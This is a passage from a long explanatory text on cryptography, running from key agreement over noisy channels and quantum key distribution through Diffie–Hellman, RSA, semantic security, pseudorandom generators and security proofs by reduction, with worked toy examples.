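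Alice picks a secret random bit and five of the broadcast bits. She XORs the secret bit with her copy of each of the five and announces the results. Bob XORs these with his own copies. If he gets the same value five times, he takes it to be the secret bit. If not, he tells Alice to throw the round away. He keeps about 15% of the rounds, and in those he is wrong only 2.3% of the time. Eve can do the same calculation, but she can't choose which rounds to keep. Her best guess is the majority of her five values, which is wrong about 6% of the time, so Bob now has a lower error rate than Eve.

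Alice and Bob next correct their remaining errors in public, which gives Eve some more information. They then use privacy amplification to remove what she knows, without needing to know which bits she has. Each bit of the final key is the XOR of a randomly chosen set of their shared bits, and they can announce the sets openly. If Eve has at least 400 bits of uncertainty about a 1,000-bit string, by a measure slightly stricter than Shannon's entropy, they can extract a 340-bit key about which she knows roughly 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average.

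Gander and Maurer's *On the Secret-Key Rate of Binary Random Variables* (1994) proves that Alice and Bob can always obtain some key in this satellite setting unless Eve's reception is perfect. They still need an upper bound on how good her reception is to know how much key to extract. They also need to be sure they are talking to each other, which takes a short shared key or some other form of authentication.

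### A broadcast too large to store

Maurer had suggested in 1992 that security could rest on a limit on Eve's memory. A satellite broadcasts random bits at very high speed, this time without errors. Alice and Bob share a short key that tells them which few positions to record. Eve can compute anything she likes from the broadcast while it lasts, but she has to decide what to keep without knowing which positions Alice and Bob are recording.

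Cachin and Maurer's *Unconditional Security Against Memory-Bounded Adversaries* (1997) gives an example in which a satellite sends 16 gigabits a second for a day and Eve can store 100 terabytes, somewhat more than half of the broadcast. Alice and Bob start with a 102-bit key. Each needs about 10 gigabytes of storage, and they have to exchange a 197-megabyte hash function in public for privacy amplification. They end up with about 6 megabytes of new key, which they can use as a one-time pad. Except with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, Eve knows at most 10⁻²⁰ bits of the new key.

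That failure probability is high by cryptographic standards, and lowering it to one in a million would require Alice and Bob to record 10,000 times as many bits, because the number of bits grows with the inverse square of the error. The satellite must also broadcast about twice as much if Eve doubles her storage, whereas one extra key bit would offset a doubling of her computing speed. Storing 100 terabytes was a major investment in 1997, but today it takes only four large hard drives.

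In return, Eve can store the broadcast only while it is being sent. Buying more storage a year later doesn't help her, and neither does learning the 102-bit key afterwards, because the broadcast is gone. Aumann, Ding and Rabin give this as their motive in *Everlasting security in the bounded storage model*, since an eavesdropper can save a conventional ciphertext and wait for faster computers or better algorithms.

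Alice and Bob don't even need the 102-bit key. Each can store the bits at randomly chosen positions, and after the broadcast they compare their lists of positions. In Cachin and Maurer's example, a broadcast of 8.6 × 10¹⁵ bits lasts two days, and each of them stores 3.3 × 10¹¹ bits. They have about 13 million positions in common, enough for a 61-kilobyte key.

### Photons that cannot be copied

Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed quantum key distribution in 1984. Alice sends Bob single photons, each polarised either upright (horizontal for 0, vertical for 1) or diagonally (one diagonal for 0, the other for 1). Bob randomly chooses an upright or diagonal measurement for each photon. If he chooses the same type as Alice, he gets her bit; otherwise he gets a random one. They then announce the types, but not the bits, and keep only the bits where the types match, about half of them.

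Eve cannot copy a photon, and she doesn't know its type while it is in transit. If she measures it and sends on a replacement, she picks the wrong type half the time, and Bob's bit is then random. As a result, a quarter of the bits that Alice and Bob keep are wrong. They check for such errors by comparing some of these bits in public. If Eve has intercepted every photon, the chance that 50 test bits all agree is less than one in a million.

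Real equipment produces some errors even when nobody is listening, so Alice and Bob attribute all errors to Eve and use privacy amplification. In the standard analysis, they keep 1 − 2h(e) bits of key per bit, where e is the error rate and h is the binary entropy function. They lose one h(e) to correcting the errors and the other to removing what Eve may have learned. No key is left once the error rate reaches 11%, where h(e) is one half.

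The key's security rests on quantum mechanics rather than on a computational problem, but the practical limits are severe. Fibre absorbs photons, and ordinary amplifiers would destroy the polarisation. Cachin and Maurer put the range at 20 to 30 kilometres in 1997. A Chinese group reached 1,000 kilometres in 2023, at about one bit of key every five minutes. China's line between Beijing and Shanghai therefore uses relay stations, each of which holds a copy of the key. Users also need authentication, and many feed the key into a conventional cipher such as the Advanced Encryption Standard, so the message's secrecy again depends on a hardness assumption.

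Western security agencies have been sceptical for these reasons. The NSA does not recommend the technique for US national security systems, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has declined to endorse it for government or military use. In January 2024 the French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies jointly wrote that it was suitable only for niche uses. All of these agencies prioritised new computational schemes designed to resist quantum computers.

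### Messages that are hard to guess

Perfect secrecy has to protect Alice even if Eve already knows that the message is one of two. Alexander Russell and Hong Wang dropped this requirement in 2002, and Dodis and Adam Smith later developed the idea as entropic security. Suppose the message has n bits and Eve's best single guess at it would be right with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. A key of roughly

n − t + 2 log₂(1/ε)

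bits is then enough to ensure that the ciphertext improves her chance of answering any question about the message, fixed in advance, by at most about ε. For a 1,000-bit message with t = 900 and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, that is 100 + 80 = 180 bits.

Alice publicly chooses a random rule for stretching the 180-bit key to 1,000 bits, then XORs the result with the message. With unlimited time, Eve can try every key and list 2¹⁸⁰ candidate messages. But the rule spreads these candidates so evenly over the messages she already thought possible that the answer to a yes-or-no question about the message is "yes" about as often among the candidates as among those possible messages.

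The scheme suits data that are already nearly random. It fails for a message like "yes" or "no", and Eve wins the guessing game of the previous section if she can choose the two messages. Alice also has to judge how much Eve already knows, which she usually can't.

### Ciphers that take too long to break

Shannon discussed limits on computing power in the third part of his 1949 paper. He defined a cipher's work characteristic, W(N), as the average work, in man-hours for instance, needed to find the key from N letters of ciphertext. A good practical cipher keeps W(N) high for as many letters as the users expect to send under one key.

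Shannon estimated that a machine testing one key per microsecond would need about 3 × 10¹² years to find the key of a substitution cipher. (It should be about 6 × 10¹², because he used half the actual value of 26!.) But codebreakers can test guesses about the table one letter at a time, as Elizabeth's spies did. If every test ruled out half the remaining keys, 88 tests would be enough. Shannon concluded from this that each small part of the message should depend on a large part of the key.

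He also saw that resisting every known attack is not enough, since new ones appear. One remedy was to design the cipher so that breaking it requires solving "some problem known to be laborious", such as a large system of complicated equations. Modern cryptographers do much the same, and McCurley (1998) lists "complexity theoretic security" among Shannon's contributions. But Shannon had no mathematical definition of "laborious", and he admitted that he could not turn these ideas into theorems.

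John Nash, the mathematician known for game theory, came closer to one. In letters to the NSA in 1955, which the transcript *John Nash on cryptography* reproduces, he observed that a key of r bits is more or less determined once the enemy has about r bits of ciphertext. Security then depends on how long the enemy needs to compute the key. Nash proposed classifying ciphers by how this time grows with r, which is like r² or r³ for weak ciphers and exponentially at best. He conjectured, without expecting anyone to prove it, that the growth is exponential for almost all sufficiently complicated ciphers, and concluded that "effectively unbreakable" ciphers were feasible.

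Nash also sent a design for a machine that shuffles stored bits according to one of two secret permutations. Even with ten storage places, it has about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ possible keys. The NSA replied that the design did not meet its security requirements, and wrote in an internal note that the principle "affords only limited security". Researchers who studied the machine after the letters became public found it easy to break.

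In *The Cryptography of John Nash*, Rivest and Shamir credit Nash with anticipating complexity theory by a decade and modern cryptography by two. The computer scientist Markus Kroetzsch thinks the claim about complexity theory goes too far. Nash doubted that his conjecture could be proved, which suggests to Kroetzsch that he didn't foresee the kind of mathematics theorists have since used to prove that many other problems are hard. In any case, the letters influenced nobody. According to NSA's *Cryptosystem proposed by Nash*, they stayed in the agency's records until 2011.

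### Secrets between strangers

Shannon and Nash both assumed that Alice and Bob already share a key. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, believed this was necessary until he read a wartime Bell report about telephone calls. It described a scheme in which the person receiving the call adds noise to the line, which drowns out the speech for anyone listening in, and then subtracts the noise. The caller needs no key. In 1970 Ellis showed that encryption should also be possible without a shared key, using lookup tables too large to build. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997.

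Ralph Merkle had a similar idea in 1974 as a student at Berkeley. Bob prepares N puzzles. Each is a short message containing a random label and a strong key, encrypted weakly enough to break in N steps. Alice picks one puzzle at random, solves it and tells Bob the label. Bob looks up the matching key, which they now share. Eve sees the label too, but she doesn't know which puzzle it came from, so she has to solve about half of them to find the key.

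Alice and Bob thus do about N steps of work each, and Eve does about N²/2. If N is a billion and each machine performs a billion steps a second, Alice and Bob each need about a second and Eve needs 16 years. But Eve could cut her time to six days with a thousand machines, and Bob has to send tens of gigabytes of puzzles to agree on a single key. In 2009 Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody proved that a quadratic gap is the best possible for protocols that use only an ideal scrambling function, so a larger gap needs a problem with more structure.

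Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman found one in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976). Everyone knows a prime number p and a base g. With p = 29 and g = 2, the exchange goes like this:

| Step | Alice | Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick a secret number | 9 | 12 |
| Raise 2 to it, and keep the remainder after dividing by 29 | 2⁹ = 512, remainder 19 | 2¹² = 4,096, remainder 7 |
| Send the remainder | 19 | 7 |
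| Raise what arrives to the secret number | 7⁹, remainder 20 | 19¹², remainder 20 |

Both get 20, because each has computed 2 to the power 9 × 12. Eve has seen 29, 2, 19 and 7. Here she can try powers of 2 until she gets 19. With a 2,048-bit prime she can't, but Alice can still compute her power in about 4,000 multiplications at most, by repeated squaring. Finding the exponent is called the discrete logarithm problem. There are much better methods than trying every exponent, and they determine how large the prime must be.

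Diffie and Hellman also described public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the key's owner can decrypt. They had no working example, but Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman supplied one in 1977, essentially the method Cocks had found. In a toy version of their system, RSA, Bob publishes 33 and the exponent 3. To encrypt 4, Alice cubes it and takes the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. Bob raises 31 to the power 7, takes the remainder again and gets 4. To find the exponent 7, he used the factors of 33, which are 3 and 11, to compute (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. He then chose 7 because 7 times the published exponent leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Anyone who can factor 33 can do the same, so real systems replace it with a number hundreds of digits long.

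Eve could break all of these systems with unlimited time, because the public messages determine the secret. The systems' security depends entirely on limits to her computing power.

### Did the theorem lead cryptographers to computation?

After proving the theorem, Shannon remarks that perfect secrecy has a disadvantage for heavy traffic because so much key must be sent, and then turns to what smaller keys can achieve. In their 1976 paper, Diffie and Hellman cite Shannon, distinguish unconditional from computational security, and dismiss the one-time pad for most purposes because it needs too much key. Cachin and Maurer likewise write that for a long time the theorem made unconditional security look impractical.

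Even so, Diffie and Hellman's paper came 27 years after Shannon's. This was partly because most cryptographers worked for governments and did not publish, and partly because the theory of which problems are hard only took shape in the early 1970s. Shannon's theorem was available throughout, so it cannot explain why the change came when it did.

Armies and governments had always used short keys, so no one needed a theorem to prefer them. Nash reached the computational standard without mentioning Shannon, but he started from a closely related fact, that a small amount of ciphertext is enough to determine a short key. Similar reasoning may therefore lead to that standard even without the theorem.

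The inventors of public-key cryptography were also trying to solve the separate problem of distributing keys. If each pair among 1,000 people needs its own key, they need 499,500 keys, and someone has to deliver all of them in secret. Shorter keys would not reduce that number. Diffie and Hellman were thinking of computer networks, where people who had never met would want to do business without waiting for a courier. Ellis was concerned with the military's burden of distributing keys, and was inspired by the noisy telephone line. Merkle later recalled that he first tried to prove that two strangers could not agree on a secret in public, and looked for a method only when he couldn't prove it.

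The founders did not weigh and reject fully developed alternatives for getting around the theorem. Wyner's paper appeared only a year before Diffie and Hellman's, and quantum key distribution, bounded storage and Maurer's public discussion came later. Hellman did know about wiretap channels, since his paper with Leung-Yan-Cheong on the subject reached the journal in the same week of June 1976 as *New Directions in Cryptography*.

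Shannon's theorem established that a short key could be proved secure only with some further assumption about Eve, the message or what Alice and Bob share, but it gave no reason to prefer an assumption about computing power. Cost better explains that choice. Computational cryptography runs as software over any existing line, and Alice doesn't need to know where Eve is or what antenna she owns. If the hardness assumption holds, a slightly longer key also makes Eve's task vastly harder, whereas a satellite that relies on Eve's limited storage has to broadcast more data as she buys more hard drives.

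## Secrecy against an eavesdropper with limited computing power

Shannon and Nash both expected some ciphers to be secure because breaking them takes too long, but neither defined what counts as breaking one. Recovering the whole message is too narrow a test, because an enemy who can tell only whether a message is an order to attack may already know enough. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then graduate students at Berkeley, worked out a better definition in 1982 and published the full version as *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984). The cryptographer Mihir Bellare, who studied under Micali, says in *Proofs Probable*, in Communications of the ACM, that people had used ciphers for 2,000 years without seriously asking what it means to break one.

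### The guessing game with a time limit

The simplest form of the definition reuses the guessing game from perfect secrecy, in which Eve names two messages of equal length and guesses which one Alice has encrypted. Eve's advantage is her probability of guessing correctly minus 1/2. Under perfect secrecy it is zero, however long she computes. Computational secrecy requires only that it be tiny when her computing time is feasible. Within that time she may use any method, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

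Katz and Lindell work through the game for a small Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter by an amount given by a repeating key. Alice encrypts a two-letter message. Half the time she shifts both letters by the same random amount, and half the time she chooses a separate random amount for each. Eve names AA and AB as the possible messages, then guesses AA if the two ciphertext letters match and AB otherwise. They match about 52% of the time if Alice sent AA and 2% if she sent AB, so Eve is right 75% of the time. Her advantage is 1/4, and she only has to compare two letters.

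### Why both changes are necessary

As Dodis showed, security with a short key requires both limiting Eve's time and allowing her a small advantage over guessing. The time limit stops her from trying every key. The allowance is necessary because even with almost no time, Eve can pick one key at random and decrypt with it. If the result is one of her two messages, she guesses that message, and otherwise she tosses a coin. When the messages are much longer than the key, a wrong key almost never produces either of them. She picks the right key with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which raises her chance of winning from 1/2 to 1, so her advantage is about 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, as Barak calculates. For a 128-bit key, that is 1.5 × 10⁻³⁹. This advantage is useless to her, but a definition requiring it to be exactly zero would rule out every cipher with a short key.

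Eve can guess a single key, try every key, or try any number in between. If she has time to try T of the 2ⁿ keys, she finds the right one with probability T/2ⁿ. According to Katz and Lindell, cryptographers generally assume that attacks on modern ciphers can do little better than this.

### Concrete and asymptotic security

One way to make "feasible" and "tiny" precise is to give numbers. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker who runs for time t succeeds with probability greater than ε. In the guessing game, ε instead limits the attacker's advantage, which is the amount by which the probability of a correct guess exceeds 1/2. Katz and Lindell consider a scheme adequate for any real use if an attacker who runs the fastest supercomputer for 200 years has at most a 2⁻⁶⁰ chance of success. Barak uses a single number, saying that a cipher has t bits of security if no attacker who takes 2ᵗ steps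 has an advantage above 2⁻ᵗ.

Users ultimately need concrete statements like these, but the statements are hard to establish and easy to misread. A guarantee for five years of computing depends on which computer the attacker has, and it doesn't cover an attacker who continues for ten years.

Theorists therefore usually describe how security grows with a security parameter n, roughly the length of the key. Alice and Bob's procedures must run in polynomial time. A scheme has computational secrecy if every polynomial-time attacker has only a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it eventually falls below 1/p(n) and stays there. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n⁵ is not, because it never falls below 1/n⁶.

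This cut-off is convenient because an event with negligible probability remains unlikely even if an attacker has a polynomial number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, the probability that at least one of n³ tries succeeds is at most n³ × 2⁻ⁿ, which is still negligible. If each try succeeded with probability 1/n³, at least one of the n³ tries would probably succeed.

An asymptotic guarantee may be worthless for short keys. Katz and Lindell imagine a secure scheme that an attacker can break with probability 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻ⁿ by computing for n³ minutes:

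| n | Time spent | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 6 weeks | Certain |
| 50 | 3 months | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500 | 238 years | 2⁻⁴⁶⁰ |

Goldwasser and Micali noticed a related difficulty. A proof might show that every attacking program fails once the key is long enough, but the length needed may differ for each program. Alice has to choose her key before Eve chooses her program, so she cannot know whether it is long enough. They therefore modelled attackers as circuits, each built for one key length, and required the size of the smallest successful circuit to grow faster than any polynomial in the key length. Each key length then has a single size threshold that applies to all attackers, but Alice still doesn't know what it is.

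The asymptotic view does explain why faster computers can help the defenders. In another invented example from Katz and Lindell, Alice and Bob need 3.2 seconds to run a scheme with n = 80, and three weeks of computing gives Eve a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of breaking it. If everyone's computer becomes four times as fast, Alice and Bob can double n and still need only 3.2 seconds, but Eve then needs more than 13 weeks for a 2⁻⁸⁰ chance.

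### Semantic security

Goldwasser and Micali wanted to let people play poker over the telephone. Encrypting a card is not enough if an opponent can still work out its colour, and Richard Lipton had shown that an earlier scheme leaked one bit of information about the hidden cards. Goldwasser and Micali therefore needed a definition of secrecy that covers every partial fact about a message.

Their answer was semantic security, which means that whatever Eve can efficiently compute about the message from the ciphertext, she can also efficiently compute without it. The definition takes into account what she already knows. Suppose, as before, that Alice sends FROG half the time and COLD and FISH a quarter of the time each. If someone asks Eve whether the message is FISH, she can say no and be right 75% of the time without intercepting anything. If Alice uses a shift cipher, Eve can work out the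 answer from the ciphertext every time, so her success rate rises to 100%. Under semantic security, the ciphertext could raise her success rate only negligibly above 75%, and the improvement would also be negligible for any other question about the message and any other starting probabilities.

Goldwasser and Micali called semantic security a polynomially bounded version of Shannon's perfect secrecy. Shannon required the probabilities of the messages to be the same before and after Eve sees the ciphertext. Under semantic security, these probabilities may change completely, and the ciphertext may even determine the message, as long as Eve cannot use this in the time she has. *On the Foundations of Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2019) describes the difference as one between information present in the ciphertext and information that someone can feasibly extract.

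Semantic security is equivalent to secrecy in the guessing game. If Eve can win the game more often than by chance, the ciphertext helps her tell which of the two messages was encrypted, so the scheme isn't semantically secure.

For the other direction, suppose Eve has a program that answers some question about Alice's message from the ciphertext. She encrypts a string of 1s of the same length under a random key of her own and runs the program on that instead. If the program does noticeably worse, Eve can use it to distinguish an encryption of Alice's message from an encryption of 1s, and so win the guessing game. If it does just as well, she can answer the question without Alice's ciphertext.

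Cryptographers therefore usually prove that a scheme is secure in the game, which is easier to work with, and get semantic security for free.

### Why public-key encryption needs randomness

In a public-key system, Eve has the encryption key too. If encryption always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, she can win the game by encrypting both messages herself and comparing the results with the ciphertext she was given.

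The toy RSA system of the previous section, with public numbers 33 and 3, fails in this way. Suppose Eve knows that the message is 4 or 5. She cubes each and takes the remainder after dividing by 33, which gives 31 for 4 and 26 for 5. If Alice sent 31, the message is 4. Larger public numbers don't prevent this, because Eve doesn't need to factor them. The encryption must include a random choice that Eve cannot repeat, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts. Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, told Communications of the ACM that this surprised many people.

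Hiding the message among random bits may not be enough, because a function can be hard to invert and still reveal some of the bits. In the Diffie–Hellman exchange of the previous section, Eve saw 2 raised to each secret number, modulo 29, and the results were 19 and 7. An even power of 2 is a square, and there is a fast test for squares modulo a prime. 19 is not a square, but 7 is, since 6² = 36 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 29. So Eve knows that Alice's secret is odd and Bob's is even. The same test works for primes of any size.

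### Encrypting one bit with squares

Nobody knows a similarly fast test for squares modulo a product of two large unknown primes. Goldwasser and Micali based their encryption scheme on this.

In a toy version, Bob picks the primes 7 and 11. He publishes their product, 77, together with 6, which is not a square modulo either prime. To send a 0, Alice picks a random number x that shares no factor with 77 and sends x² modulo 77. To send a 1, she sends 6x² modulo 77.

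| Bit | Alice's x | Ciphertext | Remainder after dividing by 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 23 | 2 |
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 61 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 73 | 3 |

The nonzero squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4. Bob divides the ciphertext by 7 and decrypts it as 0 if the remainder is one of these and as 1 if it isn't. With large primes he uses the fast test. Each bit has 15 possible ciphertexts here, so Eve gains nothing by encrypting 0 and 1 herself and comparing the results with the ciphertext.

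Bob has to choose the 6 carefully because Eve can quickly compute the Jacobi symbol even without the primes. This symbol shows whether a number is a square modulo exactly one of the primes. Every ciphertext in this scheme is a square modulo both primes or neither, so the symbol is always the same and Eve learns nothing from it.

The scheme is secure if these two kinds of number are hard to tell apart. Gauss had discussed this problem in 1801. Goldwasser and Micali called the assumption that it is hard the quadratic residuosity assumption, and they proved that, for any product, the problem is either hard on average or easy in every case. Suppose Eve has a program that is right slightly more than half the time. She can multiply a number by many random squares, which doesn't change whether it is a square, and run the program on each result. She can then compare how often the program reports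 a square with how often it does so for known squares, which gives her the right answer almost every time.

The scheme is too wasteful for long messages. With a 2,048-bit product, each bit of the message becomes 2,048 bits of ciphertext, so a one-megabyte file grows to about two gigabytes. It would be more practical for Alice to use the scheme only to send Bob a short key, and to encrypt the file with that key.

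### Stretching a short key into a long pad

This kind of secrecy is possible with a pseudorandom generator, a fast procedure that turns a short random string, the seed, into a longer one. To define its security, suppose a coin toss decides whether Eve, the eavesdropper, receives the generator's output or a truly random string of the same length, and she guesses which it is. The generator is secure if no polynomial-time strategy lets her guess correctly with probability more than negligibly above 1/2.

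Katz and Lindell describe a bad generator that copies the seed and adds one bit, the XOR of all the others. Eve checks whether the last bit fits this rule. It always does for the generator's output, but only half the time for random strings, so she can guess correctly 75% of the time whether a string came from the generator. The output might well pass other tests for randomness, such as having about as many 0s as 1s. Passing a fixed list of tests is not enough, because Eve can choose one that isn't on the list.

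A better generator starts from a secret square and repeatedly squares it modulo the product of two large primes, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. It outputs the last binary digit of each number. With 77 = 7 × 11 as the modulus and a starting value of 4, the numbers are 4, 16, 25 and 9, and the output is 0011. The sequence then returns to 4 and repeats, so 77 is far too small. With large primes, the output is pseudorandom if factoring is hard.

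A generator that adds a single bit is enough. Alice runs it on a 128-bit seed and gets 129 bits. She outputs one of them and uses the other 128 as the next seed. After eight million rounds she has eight million bits, or one megabyte.

To encrypt a one-megabyte file, Alice stretches a 128-bit key in this way and XORs the result with the file. Bob stretches the same key and XORs the result with the ciphertext to recover the file. This is the one-time pad with a pseudorandom pad, and the key is 62,500 times shorter than the message. The scheme is secure if the generator is, because anyone who could win the guessing game could also tell the pad from a random string. In practice, Alice would use a faster generator called a stream cipher.

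The pad is far from random, because at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of eight million bits can occur as pads. With unlimited time, Eve could try every key, and Shannon's theorem would apply in full. At 10¹² keys a second, trying all 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys would take her about 10¹⁹ years, nearly 800 million times the age of the universe. A ten-year search at that rate would have about a 2⁻⁶⁰ chance of finding the key.

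This calculation covers only exhaustive search, and there might be a faster attack. Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. Goldreich notes that they exist if and only if one-way functions do, and that neither exists if P equals NP.

### What Eve can still learn or do

Like perfect secrecy, computational secrecy does not normally hide the length of a message. Alice could hide it completely only by making every ciphertext as long as that of the longest message she might send. Often the length doesn't matter, but if she encrypts "yes" or "no", the length reveals the answer. Katz and Lindell also mention encrypted salaries, where Eve can tell a five-figure salary from a six-figure one, and searches of a medical database, where the number of records returned may point to a particular disease.

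Compressing a message before encrypting it can make the ciphertext's length reveal more about the message. In an attack called CRIME, the attacker gets a victim's browser to send guesses along with a secret login cookie. If a guess matches part of the cookie, the data compress better and the ciphertext is shorter. Padding messages to a standard length prevents such leaks but requires sending more data.

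Computational secrecy also assumes a limit on how much Eve can compute, but not on when she does it. Alice can switch to longer keys as computers improve, but this does not protect old ciphertexts that Eve has already stored, such as those made with the 56-bit keys of 1977.

If computing speed doubled every 18 months, the 20 doublings in 30 years would have the same effect as shortening a 128-bit key to 108 bits. Searching for a 108-bit key at 10¹² keys a second would still take about 10¹³ years. A better method of attack is therefore a greater danger to 128-bit keys than faster computers. This is why the possibility of future quantum computers, which could decrypt public-key traffic recorded today, is already a concern.

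Eve may also be able to influence what Alice encrypts, in what cryptographers call a chosen-plaintext attack. In May 1942, US Navy codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages stood for Midway Island. They had the forces there send a false report that the island was short of fresh water, and the Japanese soon reported that AF was low on water.

To cover such attacks, cryptographers let Eve request encryptions of any messages she likes, both before and after she receives the one she has to identify. In a public-key system, she can make these encryptions herself. The stretched pad fails this stronger test because, like a one-time pad, it is safe for only one message. Alice can fix this by choosing a fresh random string for each message, sending it openly, and computing the pad from both the key and that string. Katz and Lindell say that encryption schemes today should at least be secure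 against chosen-plaintext attacks.

In a chosen-ciphertext attack, Eve can also get Bob to decrypt any ciphertext except the one she is trying to read. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme is not secure against this. Suppose Eve intercepts 61, the encryption of a 1 in the table above. She multiplies it by 25, which is a square, and gets 62 modulo 77, a different ciphertext for the same bit. She asks Bob to decrypt 62 and learns that Alice sent a 1. She can also multiply a ciphertext by 6 to flip the bit inside it without knowing what it is. Goldreich's *Preface to Shafi & Silvio’s book* (2019) recounts that the inventors regarded this ability to compute on encrypted bits as more of a flaw than an advantage, and suggested using the scheme only to set up a key for another cipher.

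If Alice and Bob share a key, Alice can prevent such attacks by adding a message authentication code to each ciphertext, so that Bob refuses to decrypt any that Eve has altered. In a public-key system anyone can create valid ciphertexts, so one solution is for the sender to attach a proof that she knows the message, without revealing anything about it.

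## Proofs by reduction to a hard problem

Nobody can test a cipher against every attack a computer could carry out in feasible time. Cryptographers instead prove that anyone who breaks the cipher could also solve some well-studied problem, such as factoring large numbers. If no feasible method solves the problem, then no feasible attack breaks the cipher. Such a proof consists mainly of a reduction, a procedure that runs the attack as a subroutine and uses the results to solve the problem.

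Michael Rabin gave an early example in 1979. In his cipher, Bob publishes the product N of two large primes, and Alice encrypts a message by squaring it modulo N. To decrypt it, Eve has to find square roots modulo N. She could use any program that does this to factor N.

If N = 77, Eve might pick 10, square it to get 23 modulo 77, and run the program on 23. The square roots of 23 modulo 77 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the program returns 32, she computes 32 − 10 = 22. The greatest common divisor of 22 and 77 is 11, one of Bob's primes. If it returns 45, the same calculation gives 7, the other prime. If it returns 10 or 67, she learns nothing and starts again with a new number. The program receives only 23, whichever of the four roots Eve picked, so each attempt works half the time. The chance of 20 failures in a row is less than one in a million.

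A method for recovering random messages from Rabin's cipher could also be used to factor the cipher's modulus, since the remaining step is to compute a greatest common divisor, which is fast even for huge numbers. Recovering the messages is therefore as hard as factoring. Nobody has proved the same for RSA, and there may be a way to decrypt RSA messages without factoring.

Rabin's proof is correct, but it covers only an Eve who eavesdrops. If she can get Bob to decrypt numbers she chooses, the same reduction becomes an attack on the cipher, with Bob computing the square roots in place of her program. For example, she can send him 23 and have an even chance of learning his primes from the answer.

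### From the stretched pad to its generator

The previous section claimed that the stretched pad is secure if its pseudorandom generator is. To prove this, suppose Eve has a program that wins the guessing game against the stretched pad with probability 1/2 + ε, an advantage of ε. A second program, the tester, receives a string s that is either the generator's output or truly random, and has to tell which. It works as follows:

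1. Run Eve's program until it names two messages, m₀ and m₁.
2. Toss a coin to choose one of them.
3. XOR the chosen message with s, and give Eve's program the result as the ciphertext.
4. If Eve's program correctly guesses which message it was, answer "generator". Otherwise answer "random".

| | If s came from the generator | If s is truly random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ciphertext is | an ordinary stretched-pad ciphertext | a one-time-pad ciphertext |
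| Eve's program is right with probability | 1/2 + ε | exactly 1/2 |
| The tester answers "generator" with probability | 1/2 + ε | exactly 1/2 |

Cryptographers usually measure the tester's advantage as the difference between the two probabilities in the last row. This is ε, so Eve's advantage carries over unchanged. (The previous section counted how often the tester is right about where the string came from. That gives 1/2 + ε/2, but the two measures always differ by a factor of two.)

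The tester takes barely longer than Eve's program, since it adds only a coin toss and one XOR per bit. So if no program that runs for 2⁸⁰ steps can recognise the generator's output with an advantage above 2⁻⁴⁰, no attack that runs for slightly fewer steps can win the guessing game with an advantage above 2⁻⁴⁰.

The tester doesn't depend on how Eve's program works, so the proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Eve wrote her program for stretched pads, so it might behave strangely when the pad is truly random. Even then, its guess is right half the time, because the ciphertext contains no information about the coin toss.

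### What the proof loses with many messages

Suppose 2³⁰ people, about a billion, each encrypt one message with a stretched pad under their own key. Eve chooses two lists of messages, and a coin toss decides which list they encrypt. Her program guesses the list with an advantage of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

The proof replaces the pads with truly random ones, one person at a time. Before any replacement, Eve's advantage is 2⁻²⁰. After all 2³⁰ replacements, everyone is using a one-time pad and her advantage is zero. The average drop per replacement is therefore

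2⁻²⁰ / 2³⁰ = 2⁻⁵⁰.

The tester picks one person at random and uses s as that person's pad. It gives everyone earlier on the list a truly random pad and everyone later a pad from the generator. Whether s is random or came from the generator then affects only this one pad, so the tester's advantage is 2⁻⁵⁰. Goldreich traces this technique, called a hybrid argument, to Goldwasser and Micali.

To rule out an advantage of 2⁻²⁰ against a billion (about 2³⁰) people, cryptographers have to assume that nobody can recognise the generator's output with an advantage of 2⁻⁵⁰. If they are confident only down to 2⁻⁴⁰, the proof limits Eve's advantage to 2³⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a thousand. A hybrid argument also proves that a generator whose output is one bit longer than its seed can be used to produce a one-megabyte pad, but the bound on the advantage is then eight million times larger.

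A reduction is tight if it loses little in this way and loose if it loses a lot. Some losses correspond to real attacks. Suppose all 2³⁰ people begin their messages with the same greeting. Eve XORs the greeting with each ciphertext to get the start of each pad, which she stores in a table. She then generates pads from keys she chooses and looks each one up. With 128-bit keys, she can expect to find somebody's key after about 2⁹⁸ tries instead of 2¹²⁸. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) describes attacks on several practical schemes that likewise become n times faster when there are n users.

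### Why these proofs need an assumption

If P equalled NP, the key-testing attack from Shannon's theorem would take polynomial time, because keys are easy to check. Barak's *Cryptography* shows that Eve would then win the guessing game more than 99% of the time for some pair of messages, if the messages are at least ten bits longer than the key.

She could find the key as well. She would ask whether a matching key exists that begins with 0, use the answer to fix the first bit, and then ask about the second. For a 128-bit key, this takes 128 questions. *The Five Worlds of Impagliazzo* (Andrews, 2011) applies the same reasoning to any function that is easy to compute, and concludes that if P = NP, all such functions are easy to invert.

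A proof that some short-key cipher resists every polynomial-time attack would also prove that P ≠ NP. Until someone finds such a proof, cryptographers have to assume that some problem is hard.

Proving P ≠ NP would still not be enough to show that a cipher is secure, because it would mean only that every fast algorithm for certain problems fails on some inputs. Alice picks her key at random, so she needs almost every key to be hard to find. If Eve could find all but one key in a million, the cipher would be useless.

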